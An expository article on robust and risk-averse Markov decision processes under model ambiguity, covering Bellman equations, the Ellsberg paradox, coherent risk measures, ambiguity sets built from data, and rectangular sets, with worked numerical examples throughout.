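# Risk-averse Markov decision processes under model ambiguity

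## Decision processes, unknown models and measures of risk

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice. In each period, a planner observes the state of a system, picks an action and incurs a cost. The system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. Planners have since applied it in healthcare, ecology, telecommunications and vehicle routing, and it is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

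The textbook theory of Markov decision processes assumes that the planner knows the transition probabilities and cares only about the average cost. Work on risk-averse Markov decision processes under model ambiguity drops both assumptions. A hospital that estimates the course of a disease from a few hundred records will get some of the probabilities wrong, and a treatment plan that is best under the estimated probabilities can do much worse under the true ones. Two plans with the same average cost can also differ widely in how often they lead to very bad outcomes.

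### The decision process when the probabilities are known

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the finite case, which is already rich enough for most of the difficulties. Restated for costs, it has these ingredients:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- a cost c(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ under action a;
- a transition law P (also called a kernel), where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′ after action a in state s;
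- a probability distribution over the starting state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, so that a cost t periods ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same cost today.

The process is called "Markov" because P, the distribution of the next state, depends only on the current state and action.

In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the system moves from a start state to either a good state or a bad one, and from there it always returns to the start. Leaving the bad state costs 1 and every other move is free. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state with probability 1 − p. Action 2 swaps the two probabilities. Only the decision at the start state matters, and the planner faces it every second period.

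A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be history-dependent, meaning that the choice can depend on every state and action so far, and it may be randomised, meaning that the planner draws the action from a probability distribution. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. The simplest policies are stationary and deterministic, with one fixed action per state. They are also the easiest to store and to justify. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where a doctor would struggle to explain why a therapy was chosen at random.

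For a given policy π, the value function v^π assigns to each state s the expected discounted total cost of starting there and following π:

v^π(s) = E[ c(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ c(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² c(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … | s₀ = s ].

In the example, let q be the probability that the policy leads from the start state to the bad one. A visit to the bad state costs 1, and the system returns to the start state two periods after leaving it. The value v at the start state therefore solves v = γq + γ²v, so v = γq / (1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.7, action 1 has q = 0.3 and an expected cost of about 1.42, while action 2 has q = 0.7 and an expected cost of about 3.32.

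Three states are easy to solve by hand. For larger problems the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and the expected cost, as a function of the policy, is not convex, so a direct search is unattractive. The way out is the Bellman equation. Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from s. Then

V(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ c(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] for every state s.

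The bracketed expression is the cost of one move plus the discounted cost of acting optimally from the resulting state. The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator T, which turns any guess v about future costs into a new guess Tv. The equation then becomes V = TV, so the optimal value function is a fixed point of T.

T has exactly one fixed point because it is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose that guesses u and v differ by at most d in every state. For a given state and action, the immediate cost is the same under both guesses, so the action's two scores differ by γ times a weighted average of the differences u(s′) − v(s′). The weights are probabilities, so that average is at most d in size. Each action's score therefore changes by at most γd, and so does the smallest score. Hence Tu and Tv differ by at most γd in every state. Applying T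 repeatedly shrinks the difference between any two guesses towards zero.

This also gives an algorithm, value iteration, which starts from any guess and applies T repeatedly. After t rounds the error is at most γᵗ times the initial error, so the guarantee takes more rounds when the future is discounted less. In the three-state example with a first guess of zero, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes 52 rounds when γ = 0.9 and 733 when γ = 0.99. The planner can decide when to stop without knowing V, because if two successive guesses differ by at most ε(1 − γ), the earlier one is within ε of V. A policy that picks the best action according to that guess is then within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of optimal.

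A policy that attains the minimum in the Bellman equation at every state is optimal from all starting states, and it can be stationary and deterministic. Policies that depend on the history do no better. After any history that ends in s, the expected cost of one more action followed by optimal play is at least V(s), because V(s) is the minimum over actions. Applying this inequality over t periods shows that the expected cost of any history-dependent policy is at least V at the starting state, up to a remainder that shrinks like γᵗ.

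All of this relies on a property of averages, namely that the expected total cost equals the expected first cost plus γ times the expected cost of the rest. It relies equally on knowing P. In the example, action 1 is best when p is above one half and action 2 is best when p is below it, so a planner who doesn't know which side p lies on cannot use the Bellman equation to choose between them.

### Two urns

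One response is to put a probability on each candidate value of p, average over these values, and continue as before. There is a well-known reason to doubt that people treat unknown probabilities this way, or even that they want to.

Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportion. A person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn and wins $100 if the guess is right. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) reports that people typically do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer a bet on urn A to a bet on urn B. No assignment of probabilities to the colours in urn B fits these preferences. Preferring "black from A" to "black from B" would imply a belief that black has a chance below one half in urn B, and preferring "red from A" to "red from B" would imply the same about red, but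 the two chances have to add up to one.

The experiment comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, who tried such bets on colleagues and was interested in those who stood by their choices after reflection. Leonard Savage, whose axioms of rational choice these answers violate, was among them. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described many such people as conservative, meaning that they do not expect the worst but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply. A minority preferred the unknown urn, which is also inconsistent with any single probability, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable. These results make it hard to insist that a planner must treat ambiguity like ordinary chance, but they do not prove that a planner ought to be averse to it.

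The two urns separate two kinds of risk that a decision process mixes together. A draw from urn A involves only operating risk, the randomness that remains when the probabilities are known. Urn B adds model ambiguity, because the probabilities themselves are unknown. (The two are also called aleatoric and epistemic risk.) More data reduces only the ambiguity. A thousand draws with replacement from urn B would reveal its composition fairly well, but the next draw from urn A stays a coin toss however many draws one has seen. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, take the experiment as grounds for treating the two differently in a decision process. In their model, a parameter fixes the transition law. They average over operating risk for each value of the parameter and are risk-averse only about how the resulting expected cost varies with the parameter.

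When draws are repeated, it matters whether the urn stays the same. Suppose that urn B is either all black or all red, with equal chances. If the same urn is used for ten draws, someone who keeps betting on the wrong colour loses ten times. If a new urn is chosen at random before each draw, wins and losses tend to even out. Similarly, an unknown transition law may stay fixed over time or be redrawn each period. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément et al., 2026) builds its theory around this distinction, because the same criterion can be easy to optimise for redrawn laws and intractable for fixed ones.

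### Minimising the worst expected cost

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the urn paradox by proposing that the subject has too little information about urn B to settle on one probability, so he holds a set of them and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose that a person thinks the share of black balls in urn B lies between 30 and 70 percent, and values money linearly. A bet on either color is then worth $30 from urn B and $50 from urn A, so preferring urn A for both colors is no longer paradoxical.

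They also proved that a person's ranking of acts satisfies five axioms exactly when it orders the acts by their minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. An act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. Three of the axioms are standard: the ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and an act that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall. The other two are specific to this theory.

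Certainty-independence requires that a preference for f over g still hold after both are mixed with the same constant act, one that gives the same lottery in every state of the world. The classical axiom it weakens requires this for mixtures with any act, and so rules out a preference for hedging. Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. With urn B, for example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a winning chance of exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. The coin toss is worth $50, while each bet alone is worth $30.

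In the language of costs, the rule is to choose the policy whose worst expected cost is lowest:

minimise over policies π the maximum of E[total discounted cost under π and P] over all P in 𝒫.

Here 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the set of transition laws that the planner treats as plausible. A decision process with this criterion is a robust Markov decision process, and people often picture the maximum as the move of an opponent, nature, who picks the worst law in the set. In the three-state example, suppose p can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 and γ is still 0.9. The worst expected cost is about 2.84 for action 1 and 3.79 for action 2. Tossing a fair coin each time to choose between them lowers the worst expected cost to 2.37, because q is then one half for every p. This is the same hedge as in the urn example, and it suggests that robust planning can differ in kind from planning with a known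 law, where randomisation is never needed.

The theorem shows that the rule is coherent as a description of preferences, but it does not determine which laws an engineer should include in 𝒫. In the theorem, the set is derived from a person's choices, and two people with identical data may have different sets. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a second reading, in which the set consists of the possible distributions in a statistical problem. On that reading, the axioms lead to Abraham Wald's older minimax criterion, which minimises the largest expected loss. Robust planning normally adopts this second reading, and the quality of the plan then depends on how someone built the set.

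The rule is also more extreme than Ellsberg's own proposal, which scores an option by a weighted average of its expected value under the best estimate and its lowest expected value over the plausible distributions. The weight on the best estimate reflects confidence in it. With equal weights and a best estimate of 50 percent, a bet on urn B is worth $40. This score keeps some of the information in the best estimate and still implies a preference for urn A. Both rules imply this preference, so the urn choices alone cannot distinguish between them.

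### Putting a number on a random cost

Even when the probability law is known, the total cost of a policy is random, and the mean is only one way to summarise it. A risk measure is any rule that turns a random cost X into a single number. We can compare the usual risk measures using a single example, a cost that is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1.

Value at risk is a quantile. For a tail share τ, it is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability at most τ. The value at risk of the gamble is 0 for τ = 0.2, since the cost exceeds 0 only a tenth of the time, and 10 for τ = 0.05. The size of the loss beyond the quantile does not affect the value at risk. If the loss were ten million instead of 10, the value at risk for τ = 0.2 would still be 0.

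Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called average value at risk or expected shortfall, fixes this by averaging the cost over the worst fraction τ of outcomes, where τ is the tail share. For τ = 0.2, half of the worst fifth of outcomes cost 10 and the other half cost nothing, so the CVaR is 5. The CVaR is 10 for any τ of 0.1 or less, and it falls to the mean as τ rises to 1.

The entropic risk measure takes a different route. It is

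(1/λ) log E[exp(λX)],

where λ > 0 is the degree of risk aversion. The exponential inflates large costs before the averaging, and the logarithm brings the result back to the scale of costs. For the gamble with λ = 0.1, the expectation is 0.9 + 0.1e ≈ 1.172, its logarithm is about 0.159, and the risk is about 1.59. For small λ the measure is close to the mean plus λ/2 times the variance, an approximation that Bäuerle and Rieder use to interpret it. The variance here is 9, so the approximation gives 1.45, already a little low. As λ approaches zero the entropic risk tends to the mean, and as λ grows it tends to the worst case: it is about 7.70 at λ = 1 and 9.77 at λ = 10.

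The worst case, or essential supremum, is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability zero. For the gamble it is 10, and it would still be 10 if the chance of the loss were one in a billion.

Since these rules put anything from 0 to 10 on one simple gamble, it helps to know what a sensible rule should satisfy. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, trace the axiomatic theory to a 1999 paper by Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, who were concerned with how much capital a bank should hold against a position. For costs, a risk measure ρ is coherent if it has four properties:

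- Monotonicity: if X never costs more than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost k adds exactly k to the risk, so ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) + k.
- Positive homogeneity: scaling the cost scales the risk, so ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for every k ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: pooling does not create risk, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Monotonicity excludes a popular criterion, which scores costs by their mean plus λ/2 times their variance. With λ = 10, the gamble scores 46 and a certain cost of 10 scores 10. A planner using this criterion would therefore accept a certain cost of 10 to avoid a gamble that can never cost more than 10. The entropic risk measure, which this formula approximates for small λ, is monotone.

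Value at risk is not subadditive. Take two independent copies of the gamble and τ = 0.15. Each copy alone has a value at risk of 0, but the chance that at least one produces a loss is 0.19, so their sum has a value at risk of 10. In contrast, the CVaR is about 6.67 for each copy and 10.67 for their sum, which is less than the 13.33 obtained by adding the two separate CVaRs.

The entropic risk measure fails positive homogeneity. If the stakes of the gamble are doubled, so that it costs 20 with probability 0.1, the entropic risk at λ = 0.1 roughly triples, from 1.59 to 4.94. Since the doubled gamble is the gamble added to itself, subadditivity fails too. This is not clearly a flaw, because a loss twice as large can be more than twice as bad for whoever bears it. The entropic measure still satisfies a weaker condition, convexity, under which the risk of a weighted average of two costs is never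 above the same weighted average of their risks.

| Risk measure | Value for the gamble | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Value at risk, τ = 0.2 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic, λ = 0.1 | 1.59 | no | no | no |
| Worst case | 10 | yes | yes | yes |

All five risk measures are monotone and translation-invariant. Both properties are sensible to require of a risk measure, and both are used in the contraction proof. Benyamine and colleagues prove that the Bellman operator remains a contraction when the planner scores an uncertain transition law with any risk measure that has both properties. However, the fixed point is often not the number the planner wanted.

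All five are also law-invariant, which means that the value they assign to a cost depends only on its probability distribution, not on which events cause it. If someone's best estimate for urn B is 50–50, both urns have the same distribution of winnings under that estimate. A law-invariant rule applied to the best estimate must therefore rate the two bets equally, but most of Ellsberg's subjects did not. To capture their caution, the planner has to keep uncertainty about the probability law separate from the randomness under each law.

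The inner risk measure is the rule for luck under a given law, and the outer one is the rule for uncertainty about the law. In the gamble, suppose that the chance of losing 10 is either 0.05 or 0.2, and the planner does not know which. The mean cost is 0.5 under the first law and 2 under the second, and the CVaR with tail share 0.2 is 2.5 under the first and 10 under the second. If the planner finds the two laws equally likely and averages over them, the result is 1.25 with the mean as the inner measure and 6.25 with CVaR. If the planner instead assumes the worse law, the result is 2 with the mean, which is the robust criterion, and 10 with CVaR.

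Any planner in this position has three questions to answer, and the data settle at most part of the first:

1. Which transition laws are plausible?
2. How should the plan weigh them against each other: by a prior, by the worst of them, or by something in between?
3. How should it weigh bad luck under each law?

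## How a set of plausible models is built

A planner usually starts from a record of past transitions. For example, a machine's wear may be at level 0, 1 or 2, and the record may contain 100 transitions for one action in one state, of which 60 led to level 0, 30 to level 1 and 10 to level 2. The frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the maximum-likelihood estimate because they make this record more probable than any other distribution would. The planner can use them as the nominal model for that state and action.

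A planner with a prior can use the posterior mean instead. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters act like extra counts. One extra count per level gives 61/103, 31/103 and 11/103, or about 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11. If the prior also gives one count to a level 3 that has never occurred, that level gets a nominal probability of 1/104 instead of zero.

### Regions around the nominal model

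The true law will differ somewhat from either estimate, so the planner keeps every law that fits the record reasonably well. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, keep each law whose log-likelihood is above a threshold. They advise against the simpler method of setting separate lower and upper bounds on each probability, because these intervals can represent statistical error poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

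Most ambiguity sets are balls: they contain every law p within some radius ρ of the nominal law p̂. Four distances are common, with sums running over next states:

- Total variation is ½ Σ |p − p̂|, the amount of probability mass that has to move to turn p̂ into p. Many papers use the L1 distance, which is twice as large.
- The chi-squared divergence is Σ (p − p̂)² / p̂.
- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖p̂), is Σ p log(p / p̂).
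- The Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn p̂ into p, where work is mass times the distance it travels. It requires a notion of distance between states.

Total variation, chi-squared and KL all have the form Σ p̂ f(p/p̂) for a convex function f (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*). The function f(t) is |t − 1|/2 for total variation, (t − 1)² for chi-squared and t log t for KL.

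### Nature's one-step problem

Let w(s′) = c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) be the cost-to-go after landing in s′. The law p for a given state and action enters the Bellman equation only through the average Σ p(s′) w(s′). Nature's one-step problem is to maximise this average over the laws in the ball. If the costs-to-go at levels 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 4 and 10, the nominal expected cost is 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2.

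**Total variation.** With ρ = 0.1, nature can move a tenth of the probability mass. It does the most damage by moving this mass from the lowest-cost next state to the highest-cost one, which gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an expected cost of 3.2. If the lowest-cost state has less mass than ρ, nature empties it and takes the rest from the state with the next lowest cost, so sorting the states by cost is enough to find the worst case.

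**Chi-squared.** By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the expected cost can exceed its nominal value by at most √(ρV), where V is the variance of w under p̂. Nature attains this bound by changing each probability by a percentage proportional to w minus its mean, provided that no probability becomes negative. Here V = 9.96, so ρ = 0.1 gives a worst-case expected cost of 2.2 + √0.996 ≈ 3.20.

**Kullback-Leibler.** Choose any α > 0 and let q be the law proportional to p̂(s′) exp(w(s′)/α). A KL divergence is never negative, and writing out D(p‖q) ≥ 0 gives

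Σ p w ≤ α log Σ p̂ exp(w/α) + α D(p‖p̂).

Inside the ball the last term is at most αρ, so the right-hand side limits what nature can achieve, whatever the value of α. The limit is exact when q lies on the boundary of the ball. Nature's problem therefore has the dual formula

max Σ p w = min over α > 0 of { α log Σ p̂ exp(w/α) + αρ }.

This replaces a search over probability laws with a search over one number, α. The first term is the entropic risk measure of w with λ = 1/α. For ρ = 0.05, the minimum is at α ≈ 11.2, and the worst expected cost is about 3.26. Once ρ reaches log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3, all the mass can go on level 2, and the formula tends to 10 as α shrinks to zero.

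**Wasserstein.** Let d(s, s′) be the distance between two states. The dual formula is

max Σ p w = min over κ ≥ 0 of { κρ + Σ p̂(s) max over s′ of [ w(s′) − κ d(s, s′) ] },

where κ acts as a price per unit of work. If adjacent wear levels are one unit apart, moving mass from level 1 to level 2 adds 6 to the expected cost per unit of work, and moving it from level 0 to level 2 adds only 5. With ρ = 0.2, nature therefore moves 0.2 of the mass from level 1 to level 2, and the expected cost is 3.4.

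The sets differ much more when the log is missing a possible outcome. Suppose that the machine can also reach level 3, with a cost-to-go of 50, but never did so in the 100 entries.

| Ball | Radius | Worst law, levels 0–2 | Worst cost | Worst cost with unseen level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 3.20 | 7.20 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.47, 0.35, 0.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
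| Kullback-Leibler | 0.05 | 0.47, 0.34, 0.19 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Wasserstein | 0.2 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 3.40 | 8.50 |

Level 3 has p̂ = 0, so any law that gives it positive probability is infinitely far from p̂ in both chi-squared and KL divergence. Those balls contain only reweightings of next states that the nominal model already allows. A total variation ball also contains laws that move mass to any other state, however implausible. In a Wasserstein ball, how much mass can move to a state depends on how far away that state is. The 8.50 in the table assumes that level 3 is one unit from level 2. If it were 40 units away, the radius would be better used on other shifts of mass, and the worst cost would stay at 3.40.

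The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also affects which laws the set contains. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood region consists of the laws p with D(p̂‖p) ≤ ρ. A next state with p̂ = 0 adds nothing to this divergence, so a law in the region can give unseen states a total probability of up to 1 − exp(−ρ), or 4.9% for ρ = 0.05. The region excludes every law that gives an observed transition zero probability, whereas a KL ball in the usual order, D(p‖p̂) ≤ ρ, can contain such laws.

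These one-step problems take little computation to solve. Sorting is enough for total variation. For both KL sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui solve the one-variable dual by bisection, and the running time grows linearly with the number of states, up to a logarithmic factor for precision.

### Parametric sets

A planner can also take a family of distributions and let its parameters vary, instead of using a ball. *Markov Decision Processes Under Model Uncertainty* (Neufeld, Sester and Šikić, 2023) uses both approaches for share returns in a portfolio problem. The parametric set contains normal distributions whose mean lies within ε of the sample mean and whose covariance matrix is the sample covariance of some data within ε of the observed returns. The other set is a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of past returns, with more weight on periods that resemble the present. A KL ball around that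 distribution would be a poor choice because it would contain no distribution under which a return could fall below the worst one on record.

A parametric set is small and easy to explain, but it excludes every law outside the chosen family. A set of normal distributions, for example, will not contain the true law if returns have fatter tails, however much data the planner collects. The simplest alternative is a finite list of scenarios, perhaps one from each of several experts. With K scenarios, Nilim and El Ghaoui's robust dynamic program takes K times as long as the ordinary one.

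### The coverage guarantee

Let J(π, P) be the expected discounted total cost of policy π under law P. The planner picks a policy π̂ and computes its worst case B, the maximum of J(π̂, P) over all P in the ambiguity set 𝒫. Suppose 𝒫 contains the true law P* with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it does, J(π̂, P*) ≤ B, because B is a maximum over laws that include P*. The true expected cost of π̂ is therefore at most B with probability at least 1 − δ.

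The proof doesn't depend on how the planner chose π̂, so the policy can come from the same data as the set. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that the proof doesn't depend on the shape of the set either. A planner who dislikes B can collect more data before deploying anything.

The probability in the guarantee can be read in two ways. A frequentist treats the true law as fixed and the data as random, so the probability is how often the method would work over many datasets. A Bayesian treats the law as random given the observed data, so the probability is only as reliable as the prior. B bounds an expected cost on both readings, so operating risk remains, and a single run can cost far more than B even when the set contains the true law. The guarantee fails if the machine's behavior changes after the planner collects the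 data.

### Choosing a radius from data

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) takes its sets from the confidence regions of density estimation, so the planner can choose a confidence level and let the data determine the radius. This can be done in several ways, which give quite different results.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe the standard distribution-free region. With S states, A actions and n observations of a state and action, its L1 radius is

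√( (2/n) log( S A 2^S / δ ) ).

If the set only has to cover the one law of the machine example with 95% confidence, SA is 1 and the factor 2^S is still 2^3, for the three next states. The L1 radius is then 0.32, so nature can move 0.16 of the mass, and the worst expected cost is 3.79. Because of the factor 2^S, the number of observations per state and action has to grow about in proportion to S to keep the radius constant, so the whole dataset grows about quadratically in S.

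For the likelihood region, Nilim and El Ghaoui suggest setting the threshold by resampling the data or using a large-sample Gaussian approximation. With 100 observations of three next states, the approximation gives D(p̂‖p) ≤ 0.030, and the worst expected cost is about 3.06. The region is tighter than the distribution-free one partly because it adapts to the observed frequencies, but its coverage is approximate.

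A Bayesian planner can draw many distributions from the posterior, measure each one's distance from the posterior mean, and choose a radius that covers 95% of them. With one extra count per level, the radius of a total variation ball is about 0.10, and the worst expected cost within the ball is about 3.3.

### Many regions at once

A decision process with S states and A actions has SA unknown laws, one for each state and action. With 50 states and 2 actions, if each region independently covered its own law with probability 95%, all 100 regions would cover their laws only 0.6% of the time. The usual remedy is the union bound, which guarantees that the chance of any region missing its law is at most δ if each misses with probability at most δ/(SA). For δ = 5%, each of the 100 regions must then have 99.95% coverage. At that level, with 100 observations per state and action, the distribution-free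 formula lets nature move 46% of the probability mass in every law.

The combined set is also much larger than joint coverage requires. Suppose that the total cost depends on the average of 100 independent estimation errors, all with the same standard error. A region with 99.95% coverage for each error extends about 3.5 standard errors in each direction. In the worst case, all 100 errors lie at the same edge of their regions, so the average error is also 3.5 standard errors. But the standard error of the average is only a tenth as large, so the plan guards against an average error that is about 35 of these smaller standard errors from zero.

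Separate regions also remove links between actions. In the earlier three-state process, one unknown p between 0.4 and 0.8 governed both actions, and tossing a coin between them kept the worst expected cost at 2.37. With a separate region for each action, the worst case can combine p = 0.4 for action 1 with p = 0.8 for action 2. The coin toss then leads to the bad state with probability 0.7, and its worst expected cost is 3.32, more than the 2.84 of always taking action 1, so it no longer works as a hedge.

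One partial remedy is to limit the sum of the deviations over all actions in a state, as Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) do in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*. Nature then cannot choose the largest deviation for every action at once, which typically leads to better policies when the set comes from data. Their algorithms solve such problems for several norms and divergences, often only a logarithmic factor more slowly than an ordinary Markov decision process can be solved.

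### Guarantees without coverage

Coverage is sufficient but not necessary for the guarantee. Let w be the costs-to-go that follow from the policy's computed worst-case cost from each state. Petrik and Russell show that the guarantee holds if, at each state and for the action the policy takes there, the largest average of w over the ambiguity set is at least the average of w under the true law.

Under this condition, v̂ is at least the expected cost of one real step plus γ times the expected v̂ afterwards. Applying this inequality period after period, as in the earlier argument about history-dependent policies, shows that v̂ is at least the true expected cost.

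This condition concerns one average per state and action, so even a set with a single law can meet it. In the machine example, the expected cost has a posterior mean of 2.27 and a 95% quantile of about 2.8. Any single law with an expected cost of 2.8 yields a bound that holds with 95% probability, though that law is almost certainly not the true one. The ball that covers 95% of the posterior gave a higher bound, 3.3, because it protects against errors for all possible costs-to-go. The planner needs protection only for those of the policy in use. This argument is Bayesian. It treats the data as fixed, so w is a fixed list of numbers and only the law is random.

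The set should be chosen to suit the value function w, which itself depends on the set, so Petrik and Russell's algorithm builds the set iteratively. It starts with a small collection of candidate value functions, builds a small set that is safe for all of them, and solves the robust problem. If the set is not safe for the resulting value function, the algorithm adds that function to the collection and repeats. It may never stop, in which case the planner can use ordinary Bayesian regions wherever the safety check still fails.

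In a one-step test with five next states and a 5% allowance for error, both the distribution-free and the ordinary Bayesian bounds failed in none of 200 simulated datasets. Bounds from the new sets failed about 5% of the time, as intended. On RiverSwim, a standard six-state test problem, the new sets gave tighter bounds than the other two methods but also never failed, so some of the excess caution remained.

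Behzadian and colleagues keep the set's coverage but change its shape. They show that the robust bound is worse than the best achievable one by at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ, where a set's span is the gap between the highest and lowest average of w over its laws. In their example, two next states have a cost of −0.25 each (a gain) and the third has a cost of 1. The posterior is Dirichlet with parameters 10, 10 and 1. An ordinary ball with 80% coverage guarantees an expected cost of at most 0.06. A ball of about the same volume that penalises changes in the third probability more heavily guarantees at most −0.16. This second ball still allows large shifts of probability between the first two states, but these shifts don't change the expected cost because both states have the same cost.

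One method for larger problems solves the nominal model first, gives more weight to next states whose cost-to-go is far from a central value, and then recomputes the set's radius, because reweighting can destroy coverage. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the gap between guaranteed and nominal performance by an average factor of 2.8 with Bayesian sets and 1.6 with frequentist ones. The gap fell from 77% of the nominal return to 12% on a pole-balancing task, but only from 97% to 90% on an inventory problem.

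Both methods approximate the planner's goal, which is to find the policy with the lowest upper bound on true expected cost that holds with probability 1 − δ. Finding that policy exactly is NP-hard. In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) use a dynamic program based on value at risk instead of building a set. They show that this program corresponds to much smaller sets than the usual Bayesian regions.

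### Choosing a radius by hand

When the nominal model is a simulator, there may be no counts from the real system, so the user sets the radius by how much mismatch the plan should tolerate. Dam and colleagues use a radius of 0.5 for total variation, chi-squared and Wasserstein balls. In one test, Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a slippery grid, they planned with a slip probability of 0.3 and then ran the plans with 0.1. The success rate was 18% with total variation, 55% with chi-squared and 58% with Wasserstein, against 15% for the non-robust planner. The same radius has different effects under different distances, so a radius that worked for one may not work for another.

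A planner who finds any single radius arbitrary can use several. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes the uncertainty with a sequence of nested sets, each with its own confidence level. A law in the outermost set is then treated as possible but less plausible than one near the centre. The planner can also shrink the sets during operation as new transitions are observed.

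## Planning against the worst model one step at a time

A robust planner looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost over the ambiguity set. Searching for it directly would mean testing every policy against every transition law over an infinite future. When the law is known, the Bellman equation replaces such a search with a small problem in each state. This also works for an ambiguity set if choosing the transition probabilities in one state doesn't restrict the choices in any other state, but it usually fails otherwise.

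### Rectangular sets

For each state s, a transition law has a part P_s that gives one distribution over next states for each action. An ambiguity set 𝒫 is s-rectangular if it consists of exactly the laws formed by choosing P_s from a set 𝒫_s independently for each state. It is (s,a)-rectangular if it consists of exactly the laws formed by choosing a distribution from a set 𝒫_sa independently for each state-action pair. The name comes from geometry, because in a rectangle, unlike in a disc, the value of x does not restrict y.

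Grand-Clément gives an equivalent test. The set 𝒫 is s-rectangular exactly when, for any two laws in 𝒫, it also contains every law that matches one of them at some states and the other at the remaining states.

A set built from a separate ball around the estimated distribution for each state and action is both s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular. A budget on the total deviation over all actions in a state gives a set that is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular, and a single budget for the whole transition law gives a set that is neither. In the three-state process, one unknown p governs both actions, but the set is still s-rectangular because p affects only the moves out of the start state. If p also governed the moves out of a second state, the set would not be s-rectangular.

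### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose first that the planner has settled on a stationary policy π, which takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s). Nature then faces a decision process of its own. In each state it picks P_s from 𝒫_s, and it tries to make the discounted cost as high as possible. This is an ordinary Markov decision process whose "actions" are transition laws. As long as 𝒫 is closed, nature has a best plan that makes one fixed choice per state, and because the set is rectangular, these choices together form a law in 𝒫. The worst-case cost v^π therefore solves

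v^π(s) = max over P_s in 𝒫_s of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ c(s, a, s′) + γ v^π(s′) ].

The planner wants the action probabilities that make this as small as possible, which leads to the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over π(· | s) of max over P_s in 𝒫_s of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ c(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

The right-hand side is again a contraction, because the added maximum over P_s cannot widen the gap between two guesses about future costs. Robust value iteration therefore converges at the same rate as ordinary value iteration. In the three-state process with γ = 0.9 and p anywhere between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes 55 rounds from a first guess of zero, compared with 52 when p is known to be 0.7. Each round takes more work, because the planner has to solve a min-max problem for every state.

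V is the lowest worst-case cost that a stationary policy can achieve. For any stationary policy π, applying the robust Bellman operator to v^π cannot raise the value in any state, because the operator uses the best action probabilities instead of π's. Repeated applications cannot raise the values either, and they converge to V. So v^π is at least V in every state, and the policy that attains the operator's minimum in every state achieves V.

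A policy with memory cannot do better if each 𝒫_s is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The one-step objective is linear in both the action probabilities and P_s, so by the minimax theorem its value is the same if nature chooses first. Let P* be the law that nature would then choose, state by state. V satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for the known law P*, so no policy of any kind has a cost below V under P*, and none can have a lower worst-case cost. Grand-Clément points out that the minimax theorem does not apply directly to the total discounted cost, which is neither convex in the policy nor concave in the law. The proof needs rectangularity to apply the theorem one state at a time.

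For an (s,a)-rectangular set the equation becomes simpler. Nature's worst distribution for one action does not depend on how often the planner takes that action, so mixing actions only averages their worst cases. Some single action is at least as good as any mixture:

V(s) = minₐ max over P(· | s, a) in 𝒫_sa of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ c(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

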